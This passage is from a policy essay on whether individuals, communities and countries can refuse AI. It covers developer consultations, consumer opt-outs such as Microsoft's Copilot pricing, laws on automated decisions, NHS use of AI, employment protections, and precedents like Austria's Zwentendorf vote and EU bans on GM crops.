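Some people also hold values they refuse to trade for anything else. Baum imagines one person who thinks heavy pollution should never be allowed and another who thinks nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If both views count as infinitely strong, their sum is undefined. Someone who thinks only a human should ever decide on parole may hold a similar view. Officials could cap everyone's strength of feeling, but that would change what such people believe.

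A different approach is to guarantee that nobody does too badly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to maximise total welfare while keeping every person above a chosen floor. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared AI answers. Standard training left some of them worse off than the baseline. A floor can prevent that, but it lowers average welfare somewhat.

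The baseline, however, is a model that chooses between answers at random, not a world without the model. Suppose a refuser values "none" at 0, B at −3 and A at −5. Choosing between A and B at random would give her −4 on average, so under the guarantee a system that always picks B counts as an improvement of 1, although it leaves her 3 worse off than having no system. To protect refusers, the guarantee would have to use "none" as its baseline. But if every refuser had to be at least as well off as under "none", one of them could again block every system, so the office would need to allow some loss or compensate people for it.

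The remaining approach is to give different people different outcomes. Conitzer and colleagues compare it to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up. The office could keep enough staff to answer about 35% of calls and let callers choose. This would suit people who want only to avoid talking to AI, and it might cost less than arguing about which system to build. It wouldn't satisfy people who want nobody to have an AI helpline, because about 65% of callers would still be using one. It also wouldn't work for a dangerous system, because the danger would affect everyone.

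When a decision can't be divided, people can still share the chance of getting their way. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule that picks a person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody has a reason to lie under this rule, and the refusers would have a 35% chance of getting no system. But the rule doesn't account for how much people care. It can do very badly when a small group feels strongly and a large majority has a weak preference the other way, which may well describe some refusers and the users they live among. A lottery is also a reckless way to decide whether to build something nobody could undo.

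## Can people say no in AI developers' consultations?

A public office that asks people about an AI helpline can include "none" as an option. AI developers have consulted the public several times since 2023, but they have mostly asked how their systems should behave. They wanted answers they could use to shape a model, so their methods gave people little opportunity to say they didn't want one.

### Writing rules for a chatbot

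*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans in 2023 to write rules for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues believe the resulting language model was the first trained on principles that members of the public had written together.

The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The screening admitted only people who reported discussing generative AI with friends or family in the past month and reading news articles about it in the past four months. Participants didn't have to use AI, so someone who had read a lot about it and decided against it could take part, but the screening excluded people who avoid the subject.

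The researchers added the screening because their pilots without it had attracted a lot of spam. They assumed it wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. This isn't very reassuring, because far more people have heard of ChatGPT than have recently both read about generative AI and discussed it.

The instructions began "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and told participants that many people would use it. On Polis, a platform for large online discussions, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The researchers wrote the first 21 statements because pilot participants who saw no examples had often gone beyond the intended scope. None of the 21 was a proposal to have no chatbot. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own.

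Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and any they considered irrelevant. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a model's principles doesn't give it the means to report anything. By the same test, they would probably have removed "This chatbot should not exist". They have published their data, so other researchers could look for statements like that.

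The next step favoured rules that nearly everyone could accept. The researchers used voting patterns to sort participants into two groups, then scored each statement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement that 90% of both groups support scores 0.81, while one supported by 95% of one group and 70% of the other scores 0.665. This scoring protects a minority from rules it dislikes but doesn't help it get a rule it wants. If 30% of each group had wanted no chatbot, a statement asking for that would have scored 0.09.

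The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. They chose 95 because Anthropic's existing principles contained that many, and they thought training was more likely to work if the two sets were similar. But fixing the number in advance meant the chatbot would get all 95 rules however little people agreed with them. If a third of the participants had voted against every statement, the cut-off would have been lower.

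Of the rejected statements that Huang and colleagues list, "AI should not give advice" is the closest to a refusal of AI. They left it out because too few participants agreed with it, though they don't report the vote. Whoever wrote it may still have wanted some AI, such as a chatbot that translates letters but never recommends anything. Low agreement is also a fair reason to leave a rule off a shared list.

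Still, the researchers could have trained a model on this rule. They turned each successful statement into an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", and "Choose the response that gives the least advice" would have worked as one. Developers can therefore train a model to respect people's refusal of AI for a particular task.

The researchers' own examples included a milder rule, that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice. That rule didn't reach the final list either, although Anthropic's existing principles discouraged medical, legal and financial advice. On this point, the public's rules were more permissive than the company's. Yet most Americans in YouGov's later survey wanted AI tools barred from giving medical information. The questions differed and the surveys were years apart, but the screening may also help explain the contrast.

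Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. People who compared the two found them about equally helpful, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine areas tested. This is good evidence that the public can help improve a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the public wanted one. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't ask for public input into governance decisions, and that their work could distract from the need for it.

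### What later consultations asked

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company consulted people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with Claude users. Anthropic (2026) also published the first results of Anthropic Public Record, a survey that included people who don't use AI. The table compares these exercises with the 2023 experiment and with PRISM, the survey in which people wrote instructions for a language model.

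| Exercise | Participants | Could non-users take part? | What participants did | Nearest thing to "no AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Yes, if they had recently read about and discussed generative AI | Wrote and voted on rules | Voting against a rule |
| PRISM, in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries | Apparently | Wrote instructions for a model | Naming unwanted behaviour |
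| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Apparently | Ranked four answers to each prompt | Objecting in a written explanation |
| Anthropic, interviews | 80,508 people in 159 countries | No, they needed a Claude account | Described what they wanted from AI | Describing a worry |
| Anthropic, Public Record | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Yes | Answered survey questions | Choosing no AI in their own job |

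The PRISM replies show how much people disagree even when they are only describing a chatbot. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 15% of respondents mentioned whether a model should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and the rest had mixed feelings. One respondent called the idea "very creepy". Another 11% mentioned guardrails, which limit what a model will say. About two-thirds of this group wanted guardrails and almost a quarter objected, often because they saw guardrails as censorship.

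A developer that keeps only the rules with broad support has to settle such disputes itself. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that companies could instead adapt models to people's different values. This would help a user who wants a machine to sound like a machine, but not someone who fears that AI will replace human relationships, because whether that happens depends on what other people use.

OpenAI also gave its participants a fixed set of four answers to each prompt. They ranked the answers, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants could write that no AI should answer the question, but they still had to rank all four. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether participants wanted a chatbot, because someone who wanted none could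 still have ranked every set of answers as the model did.

OpenAI turned widely shared preferences into proposed changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility". It acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants. OpenAI later wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that such exercises help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That aim is worthwhile, but it doesn't extend to whether people have AI at all.

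Anthropic asked its users, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" People who want no AI were unlikely to have a Claude account, and the question wasn't designed for them. Anthropic sorted the answers into nine kinds of hope, except for the 1% of people who expressed none. It acknowledges that participants had already found AI worth using, and that asking about hopes first may have made them more positive. Even so, 22% worried about losing their autonomy, a category that includes "forced AI adoption".

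Anthropic Public Record gave people the clearest chance to say no. Anthropic asked how much AI involvement they wanted in their own job for each of 14 tasks, and on most tasks a majority wanted none. Nearly half wanted none even for research and data analysis, where they rated AI most highly. People were more willing to accept AI for tasks they thought it did well, so some of this reluctance may fade as AI improves. Respondents also picked three actions that would help ensure AI serves humanity, and 27% included slowing its development for safety.

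In response to the survey, Anthropic wrote that AI companies alone should not set the direction of AI. It pointed to its policy proposals, which include giving the government authority to block or recall dangerous AI systems. It didn't announce any change to its own products, so although the survey included non-users, what they said about their jobs had no stated effect on what Anthropic sells to their employers.

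### What the companies' own rules offer

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or insufficiently beneficial AI to models with harmful values, too little knowledge or too little wisdom. A better model would remedy all of these, but it wouldn't help Mac Eoghain, the translator.

The constitution also gives people little to appeal to. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, complains in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic gives directions to its model but no assurances to users, who have no way to object if it fails to protect them. The problem is presumably worse for people who never chose Claude but have to deal with it because a bank or an employer chose it.

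Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft also released a 37-page draft code in September 2026 to guide its in-house models from 2027. The company has asked for feedback, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. An open request for comments can reach people a survey of users would miss, but those who respond are rarely typical of the public.

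The main aim of Microsoft's draft is for humans to keep meaningful control over superintelligence. People who want nobody to build superintelligence would surely prefer one that humans control to one that humans don't. But in setting this aim, Microsoft assumes that somebody will build it, and people who answered "never" in the Future of Life Institute's poll reject that assumption.

### Tests that can't end in "no"

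Refusal is also missing from the tests researchers use to evaluate AI. Abramovich and Ma argue in *Evaluating Refusal* that these tests assume development will continue. If a test shows that a model is biased, developers try to make a less biased one. Abramovich and Ma call this a "reformist" change, the philosopher André Gorz's term for improvements that leave the same people in power. They worry that such improvements may placate critics who wanted more.

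They also object to the expectation that critics support their complaints with technical tests. The people a system harms often can't run one, so researchers may overlook them or wait for an expert to confirm what they said.

In the 2023 experiment, raters chatted with two models at a time and chose the better reply. They had no way to say that they would rather ask a person than use either chatbot.

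Abramovich and Ma want evaluations to examine how widespread use of AI would affect non-users as well as users, and whether people could refuse it without being penalised. They don't design such a test, but a school, for example, could compare pupils who use a chatbot with pupils who spend the same time with a teacher, and decide beforehand what result would lead it to reject the chatbot. This would cost more than comparing two chatbots. It could also take a year, and the company would have replaced the model by then.

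Their example of a company that said no is Procreate, which makes a drawing app. It refused to add generative AI because it believes the technology depends on stolen data and devalues human creativity. That decision may also have suited many of its customers, who draw for themselves. A company that sells chatbots would have to give up much more than Procreate did to refuse generative AI.

Abramovich and Ma acknowledge that their paper is short and mostly theoretical. They warn against treating non-users as future users, but they also recommend that developers find out why people refuse AI and use the answers in their designs, which could simply lead to a product that fewer people refuse. They recognise that taking refusal into account could keep people from valuable uses of AI, so they want evaluators to consider refusal without putting it above everything else.

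### Why developers ask about behaviour

Developers have reasonable grounds for asking only how their AI should behave. A company controls its own products but not its rivals'. If it stopped building advanced AI, its customers could switch to a rival, and people who want no AI would still be living with advanced AI, possibly from a company that took less care.

This is a strong argument against expecting one company to satisfy people who want nobody to build AI. It is much weaker when the company controls the outcome, as it does when deciding whether callers to its own helpline can reach a person. Developers may also be in a collective trap like the students', each building AI partly because the others do. A developer in that trap has good reason to tell governments how many people want no AI, and to support rules that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic's proposal to let the government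 block dangerous systems is a step toward such rules, but it wouldn't help people who object to safe ones.

"Do not build it" also gives developers nothing to train on, but they can use consultations for more than training. When OpenAI reviewed the proposed changes to its Model Spec, it considered risks that participants' rankings couldn't reveal, such as mass manipulation. The people who decide which products to launch could consider refusals in the same way.

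A thousand survey participants have no authority to approve or reject AI on society's behalf. Huang and colleagues are careful not to present their participants' views as the will of the American public. Other developers should be equally careful not to treat people's help in writing a chatbot's rules as consent to the chatbot.

### What a developer could do

The easiest improvement would be to include non-users. Anthropic has shown that a company can survey them in large numbers, though its online sample still missed people who avoid the internet. The survey would also have to ask why they don't use AI. Broader sampling can lower the quality of the data, because people who know little about AI may give careless or confused answers. Huang and colleagues tried explaining the subject to participants in their pilots and still had problems with the data. A longer explanation might help, but it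 would cost more and could influence people's answers.

Developers could also offer the no-AI option. After people rank four answers, OpenAI could ask whether an AI should answer that kind of question at all. For example, if most participants thought that only a person should respond to someone in despair, the company could train its model to direct such users to human help sooner. Adding the question would take little effort and would give the company data to train on, at least for particular tasks. The question would need to distinguish between not wanting to use AI oneself and thinking that nobody should use it. If people rejected the whole system, only the company's managers could act on that, and they might not.

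Companies should publish the answers they reject, including how many people said they wanted no AI and why the company set those answers aside. OpenAI and Huang et al. have already released data from their consultations, so this would take little extra work. Readers could then see whether a company had dropped a statement because nobody supported it or because the company couldn't use it. But written answers can reveal who wrote them, so someone would have to remove personal details. Campaigners might also flood an open consultation to raise the count. Publishing the answers wouldn't oblige the company to act on them, but it would make them harder to ignore.

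Developers could make a stronger commitment by saying in advance what result would stop a launch. A company might promise not to sell an AI supervisor if most workers said they would refuse to work under one. The promise would mean little unless the company published it before the survey and let somebody independent write the questions. Keeping the promise could cost the company a lot of money while a rival launched the same product.

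If Anthropic had promised not to offer AI for any task where most people didn't want it used in their own jobs, it would have had to withdraw from most of the 14 tasks in its survey, and many workers who want help with those tasks would have lost it. A better condition for workplace products might be that employees can decline them without a penalty. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees. Anthropic could ask for this condition in such contracts, though it would have trouble checking whether managers kept to it.

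Finally, developers could train models to respect people who decline AI while someone else is using it. If an AI assistant phones a clinic to book an appointment and the receptionist says she doesn't talk to machines, the assistant could apologise, end the call and ask its user to ring instead. An assistant taking notes in a meeting could stop when someone objects. Developers can train this in the usual way, by rewarding responses that respect the person's wish over ones that argue or pretend to be human. The public's rules from 2023 already favour responses that make clear they come from an AI and respect personal boundaries.

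They also favour responses that are as helpful as possible to the user, and the two aims would often conflict. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts. A better rule would take account of what each person stands to lose. One user Anthropic interviewed, a Ukrainian who cannot speak, built a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk with friends. Letting a friend's objection to AI switch off such a tool would silence the person who depends on it.

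A model also can't act on an objection that doesn't reach it, so this training wouldn't help a patient who never learns that a clinic uses AI. Users who found such a model inconvenient could switch to one without this training, unless a rule required every developer to train models this way.

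## Can a person opt out of AI today?

People who have no influence over how companies design AI may still try to avoid it, although 70% of British adults think doing so would be difficult or impossible. Suppose an office worker in Manchester tries to avoid AI for a week. She has to look things up on her phone, renew her office software, apply for a loan, see a doctor and do her job. With some patience she can switch off much of the AI on her own devices, but she has far less control over what her bank, hospital and employer use.

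### Her phone and search engine

She can easily avoid AI in her search engine. DuckDuckGo has a version without AI, and the online guide *Removing Intrusive AI from stuff* explains how to make it the default. Avoiding AI in her browser isn't much harder. FlowingData's *Firefox will provide option to turn off AI features* (2026) quotes an announcement in which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said it had heard from many people who "want nothing to do with AI". Firefox now has a single switch that turns off all its AI features. According to Mozilla's *Old habits die hard*, the setting stays in place after updates. But the switch only affects the browser, so websites can still show her chatbots or articles written by AI.

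Turning off AI on the phone takes longer. In WhatsApp she has to turn off suggested replies and AI stickers in one menu and message summaries in another. Whether she can uninstall Gemini, Google's assistant, depends on who made the phone. TechRadar's *How to turn off AI in the apps you use every day* recommends switching off "Gemini Apps Activity", but that setting mainly controls whether Google keeps a record of her conversations, so she could follow the steps and wrongly believe she had got rid of Gemini.

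Avoiding AI features and keeping one's work out of AI training are separate goals, and a setting for one may not affect the other. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, covers both. EFF thinks people should always be able to opt out of training, but what they can turn off varies by product. Briceño (2025) reported that Google and LinkedIn let users opt out of AI features, while Meta gave them no way to decline its AI tool. The first step in another EFF guide, *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, is to find out whether you are already using AI.

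The office worker can do all of this for free, but it takes an evening and some technical confidence, and she may have to check again whenever a company adds a feature.

### Her office software

Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the home versions of its Microsoft 365 software and raised the price. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a British Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot, while a "Classic" plan without it costs £59.99. Existing subscribers could therefore decline Copilot and pay £25 less a year, but Microsoft stopped offering Classic to new customers.

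Many subscribers may also not have known about Classic, the cheaper plan without Copilot. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft on behalf of about 2.7 million customers. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told subscribers about Copilot and the higher price in two emails and a blog post, none of which mentioned Classic. The price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159. To find Classic, a subscriber had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid Classic to keep more people on the more expensive plans.

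*Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes Microsoft's defence. Microsoft accepts that the emails and the blog post left out Classic. It argues that software subscribers expect changes, and that Classic was a temporary offer to keep customers who were already leaving. It also points to a later blog post and a support article that mentioned the plan. Maddocks doubts these arguments will succeed, because the emails seemed to set out customers' options but omitted a cheaper one.

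The case was still before the court in July 2026, when Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation. The CMA says in *Microsoft* (2026) that it has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year. Microsoft has offered Australian customers a refund if they switch to Classic, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*.

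Even if Microsoft wins the case, subscriptions are poor evidence that people want AI, because a customer who renewed without knowing about Classic looks the same in the sales figures as one who was glad to have Copilot. Microsoft also let customers disable Copilot from January 2025, but a customer who does so and stays on the newer plan is paying for AI she has refused to use. Microsoft says that Classic will get no further AI updates, which would suit someone who wants no AI, but also that it will eventually discontinue the plan.

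### Her loan application

The best-known legal protection against automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The rule covers, for example, a bank whose software rejects a loan application without anyone looking at it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to a credit agency that only calculates a score, if lenders rely heavily on that score in deciding whether to lend.

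The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The EU may change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later piece, *The Digital Omnibus*, reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member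 states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

The office worker in Manchester has a weaker version of this protection. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament relaxed its rule on automated decisions in 2025. A British bank now has more freedom to let a computer decide alone, as long as it tells applicants and lets them contest the decision and have a person review it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

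California's privacy regulator adopted its own rules in 2025 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. People can opt out in advance, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and work-allocation systems are also exempt. California's privacy law doesn't apply to data covered by federal financial and medical privacy laws, which leaves much of the data held by banks and hospitals outside the rules.

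| | Which decisions count | What a person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious decisions that a computer makes alone | Not to face one, unless an exception applies, and then usually human review |
| UK | Serious decisions that a computer makes alone | An explanation that this happened, human review and a chance to contest it |
| California | Significant decisions without real human involvement | To opt out or, in many cases, to appeal to a person |

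In all three places, a bank can avoid most of these duties by having an employee consider the software's recommendation before deciding. The employee has to exercise real judgement, but an applicant would struggle to prove that the employee had simply approved whatever the software recommended.

These laws give people a right to human involvement, not a right to a decision made without AI. That will satisfy the many people who accept AI as an assistant, but it doesn't help the roughly half of Americans in the Rutgers survey who wanted no AI at all in decisions about loans or jobs. If the office worker shares that view, her best option is to look for a lender that still decides without AI, and she would have to trust the lender's claim that it does.

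### Her doctor

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) doesn't have to let patients opt out of AI that helps clinicians treat them. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) explains that the NHS treats such tools like digital X-rays or electronic records, which patients can't opt out of either. Patients can stop the NHS from using their confidential information for research and planning, but this opt-out doesn't affect their own treatment.

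Most of the public wants more than this. In March 2026 the researchers asked 2,093 UK adults about four uses of AI: reading test results, summarising appointments, checking medical images and deciding how urgently someone needs to be seen. For each use, between 58% and 63% thought patients should be told in advance and able to opt out. Another 16% to 18% thought patients should be told but not given a choice.

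Patients can't decline something they don't know about. The NHS must tell them when AI processes their personal data, but for most tools a privacy notice on a website is enough. King's College London cites a Patients Association finding that only 10% of patients say they were clearly told when AI was used in their care. People also overestimate how many general practitioners use AI for clinical decisions. The median guess was 39%, but the figure in a 2025 survey was 8%.

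A patient can ask her doctor not to use AI. If the doctor uses it to take notes, she can object only if she knows it is recording, and the doctor can type the notes instead, which takes a few more minutes. Avoiding AI is harder with medical images, because a specialist has to be free to read them without the software. Triage may be the hardest case. If an AI ranks 200 patients by urgency and she asks a nurse to assess her separately, the nurse still has to place her in a queue that the AI has ordered, so the AI affects how long she waits even if it never sees her records.

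The comparison with X-rays is fair in that a hospital can't run a separate system for every technology a patient dislikes. But it is weak for AI tools that suggest a diagnosis or determine who waits, because a digital X-ray does neither. The case for an opt-out is strongest where a clinician can easily do the work without AI, as with writing notes. Where declining AI would mean a delay, the hospital should at least tell patients how long it would be.

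Some of the demand for opt-outs may fade with experience. Among the 8% of adults who said a health professional had used a chatbot in a consultation with them, 54% felt comfortable with it. Only 24% of the other adults thought they would feel comfortable. But the first group was 171 people, and they may already have been more relaxed about AI.

### Her job

Employers can generally tell staff which tools to use, so an office worker who refuses to use AI risks being disciplined unless the law protects her reason for refusing, as discrimination law sometimes does. Courts have more experience with objections to older technology, and one American case is particularly similar to a refusal to use AI.

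In 2012 Consol Energy, a coal company, introduced a hand scanner to record miners' hours at a mine in West Virginia. Beverly Butcher, an evangelical Christian who had worked there for decades, believed that using it would link him to the Mark of the Beast, the sign of the Antichrist in the Book of Revelation. The company let two workers with injured hands enter their numbers on a keypad instead, but it refused to exempt Butcher, and he retired. A jury found that the company had failed to accommodate his religion, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld awards of more than $580,000. The court considered whether Butcher's belief about the scanner was sincere, not whether it was correct.

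That case was easy because the keypad cost the company almost nothing. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court held that an employer who denies a religious request must show that granting it would place a substantial burden on the business. A firm could probably excuse one employee from using an AI meeting assistant without such a burden. It would have a much better argument for denying her request if she refused to use a system that the whole team used to process orders.

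American law can also protect moral beliefs that someone holds as strongly as a religion. British law protects philosophical beliefs, and tribunals have accepted ethical veganism and a belief in man-made climate change. The belief must be more than an opinion based on current information, and it must concern an important part of human life. An employee who refuses to use a chatbot because it makes mistakes would probably fail that test. Someone who believes people should not hand over creative work to machines, and lives accordingly, would have a better chance. This is odd, because an employee who would change their mind in response to evidence gets less protection than one who wouldn't. Even an employee with a protected belief may have to follow a rule that applies to everyone if the employer has a good reason for it.

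A member of Gur, the Hasidic group whose rabbis restricted AI, could show an employer a religious ruling. Mac Eoghain, the Irish translator, would have to persuade a tribunal that his commitment to his craft is a belief the law protects. He would also have to be an employee or close to one, which a freelancer usually isn't.

### Being left alone, or having somewhere else to go

So far the office worker has mostly relied on a negative right not to be forced to use AI. But if a bank closes its branches and answers its phone with a chatbot, she can't speak to a person even though nobody has forced her to do anything. A positive right would oblige someone to provide an alternative.

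One argument for a positive right, made in 2023, concerns older people. Some of them have good reasons to refuse AI, including that nobody can fully explain how it works and that they don't want to spend their remaining years learning to live with it. A right merely to be left alone becomes worthless to them as familiar services disappear. On this argument, society should therefore keep some of those services going, for example by letting people reach a utility company by speaking to a person, because older people helped build the society that is now changing around them, they are often vulnerable, and keeping a human on the phone doesn't endanger anyone. By the same argument, they should not have to prove that their refusal is rational, just as patients don't have to when they refuse treatment.

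These are good reasons for a human alternative, but they don't justify reserving it for the old. The argument leaves open whether younger people who refuse AI should have the same right, and uses age as a rough sign of vulnerability when money is short. Age is a poor guide to who objects. In the King's College London survey, 49% of people aged 18 to 24 opposed the NHS using AI in clinical decisions, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. But older people were more than twice as likely as the youngest group to insist that a professional always review AI decisions about their care. A rule based on need would also include a 30-year-old whose disability makes chatbots unusable.

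The human alternative also doesn't have to be as good as the AI. No human helpline can answer everyone instantly at three in the morning, so a right to identical service would either fail or force the office to make its AI worse. But if callers wait two minutes for the AI and two hours for a person, the choice isn't worth much. For essential services, a sensible minimum would be that nobody loses money, treatment or a legal entitlement because they asked for a human, even if they wait somewhat longer.

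Some existing and proposed rights partly protect people who want to opt out of AI. Legal scholars such as Dariusz Kloza have argued for a right not to use the internet, which would matter most if public offices and other essential services had to remain available offline. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life and protection against the misuse of personal data. Voters in Neuchâtel approved a similar clause in 2024. These clauses mainly bind public authorities, and courts and legislatures still have to work out what they require in practice.

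People who stay offline can still be exposed to AI. They could post a paper form and receive a letter back without knowing that an AI had read the form and drafted the reply. To protect people who refuse exposure to AI, a right to opt out would have to cover how the recipient handles the form.

### Who should pay for the human?

Electricity companies faced this question with smart meters, which send readings automatically. Some customers refused them because they worried about privacy or radio waves, so the companies had to keep sending someone to read the old meters. California's utility regulator let the state's largest electricity company charge these customers $75 at first and then $10 a month for up to three years. The total is up to $435, or $190 for customers on low incomes. Vermont prohibited fees for refusing a smart meter.

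California's approach makes sense if the refuser causes the expense, since other customers would otherwise pay for someone else's choice. Vermont's makes sense if the company causes it by changing a service the customer was happy to keep. Both the refuser and the company cause the expense, so it helps to look at where the money goes.

Suppose an office answers 100,000 calls a year. A call costs £6 with staff and £1 with AI, so switching completely would save £500,000. If a tenth of callers still want a person, the office saves £450,000 instead. It could charge those callers £5 a call to recover the other £50,000, or it could accept the smaller saving. For an essential service, accepting the smaller saving seems fairer, because the office is still far better off than before and a fee would mean that only people with money could refuse AI.

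Each call to a human costs more as fewer people refuse AI. If an office has to pay someone £30,000 a year to be available and only 1,000 callers want a human, each call costs £30. Charging callers the full cost would drive more of them to the AI and raise the price for those who remain. Fees can therefore end a human service that many people would have used at the old price. But above some cost per call, the money would do more good elsewhere, and several small offices might have to share one human line.

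Nobody needs to subsidise optional products for people who avoid AI. If an artisan bakery takes orders only by telephone, customers who like that can pay more for it. Microsoft, however, raised the price of its software when it added Copilot, so a customer who wants the old software at the old price isn't asking anyone else to pay for her refusal.

### Are opt-outs enough?

Opt-outs can satisfy most people who refuse AI only for themselves. The office worker can search, browse and write without AI, as long as companies keep offering the choice and tell her about it. The main exception is her job, where an opt-out doesn't help if her manager requires her to leave the AI on.

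An opt-out from exposure to AI works when the service can separate one person from everyone else. A doctor can type one patient's notes by hand, but a hospital can't give one patient a queue that AI had no part in. A colleague's assistant may summarise the office worker's emails whatever settings she has chosen. Opt-outs from smart meters had the same limit. A customer in a block of flats could keep her old meter, but if she objected to radio waves, her neighbours' meters still sent them.

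Opt-outs also don't remove the pressure to use AI because others do. An off switch is little help to a student who would fall behind if they were the only one in the class to turn AI off.

*People Have the Right to Refuse AI* (Paris, 2026) argues that AI need not become ubiquitous if enough people decline to use it. In a small example of such pressure, Mozilla built its off switch after hearing from users who wanted no AI. But Mozilla went on developing AI features for everyone else, and companies whose main product is AI have less reason to make refusal easy. They may also cite an off switch as proof that nobody has grounds to complain.

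A person who wants nobody to have AI can't achieve that just by opting out herself. An office worker could avoid chatbots all week, and companies would still keep building more powerful ones. To stop them, she would need other people to refuse AI too, or a government to step in.

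## Can a town or a country refuse AI?

Governments have refused technologies that were ready to use and that many of their own citizens wanted. In 1978 Austrians voted to keep a finished nuclear power station shut, and in 2015 the European Union let its member states ban genetically modified crops it had already approved. Both refusals have largely held, although the technologies still affect people in those countries in some ways.

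### A finished nuclear power station

Austria's parliament unanimously ordered a nuclear power station, and construction began in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. The plant cost about 5.2 billion schillings, roughly €1.4 billion in recent money, and was meant to supply about a tenth of the country's electricity. In 1976 the government began a campaign to teach the public about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The campaign started a public argument, and large demonstrations against the plant followed. On 5 November 1978, with the plant complete, voters rejected a law that would have let it start up, by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709 (50.47% to 49.53%).

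The plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had switched sides. Turnout was 64%, so fewer than a third of registered voters voted no. Some of them may have been voting against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky rather than the plant, because he had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Vorarlberg, the province furthest from Zwentendorf, voted about 85% against, and without its votes the yes side would have won.

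The result was narrow, but it has lasted. Within six weeks parliament banned using nuclear fission to supply the country's energy. Some politicians tried to reverse the ban, but their efforts faded after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and in 1999 parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law.

But Austrians did not end up free of nuclear power. The country imports electricity, and some of its neighbours run nuclear plants. Austrian suppliers must now document where their electricity comes from, and they avoid nuclear power on paper, but nobody can sort the current in a shared grid by origin. The vote also couldn't protect Austria from reactors in other countries, and fallout from Chernobyl, about 1,000 kilometres away, contaminated Austrian farmland. A coal-fired power station was built near Zwentendorf to replace some of the lost supply.

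### An approved crop

The EU assesses the safety of each genetically modified (GM) crop for all its members together, but some governments kept objecting to crops that had passed. *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave them two ways to refuse. First, while a company is seeking approval for a crop, a government can ask it to leave the country out of the application, without giving a reason. The exclusion takes effect unless the company objects within 30 days.

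If that fails, or if the government didn't ask, it can still ban the crop after approval, but only for a compelling reason. The directive lists seven kinds: environmental policy, town and country planning, land use, social and economic effects, keeping GM material out of other products, agricultural policy and public policy. A government can't rely on public policy alone, and none of its reasons may conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. It must also send the European Commission a draft of the ban and wait 75 days, though it doesn't have to follow the Commission's comments.

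For crops already approved or under review, governments had until 3 October 2015 to ask for an exclusion. Seventeen countries did so, along with four regions in Belgium and the United Kingdom. Many governments had evidently wanted to refuse these crops but couldn't show they were unsafe.

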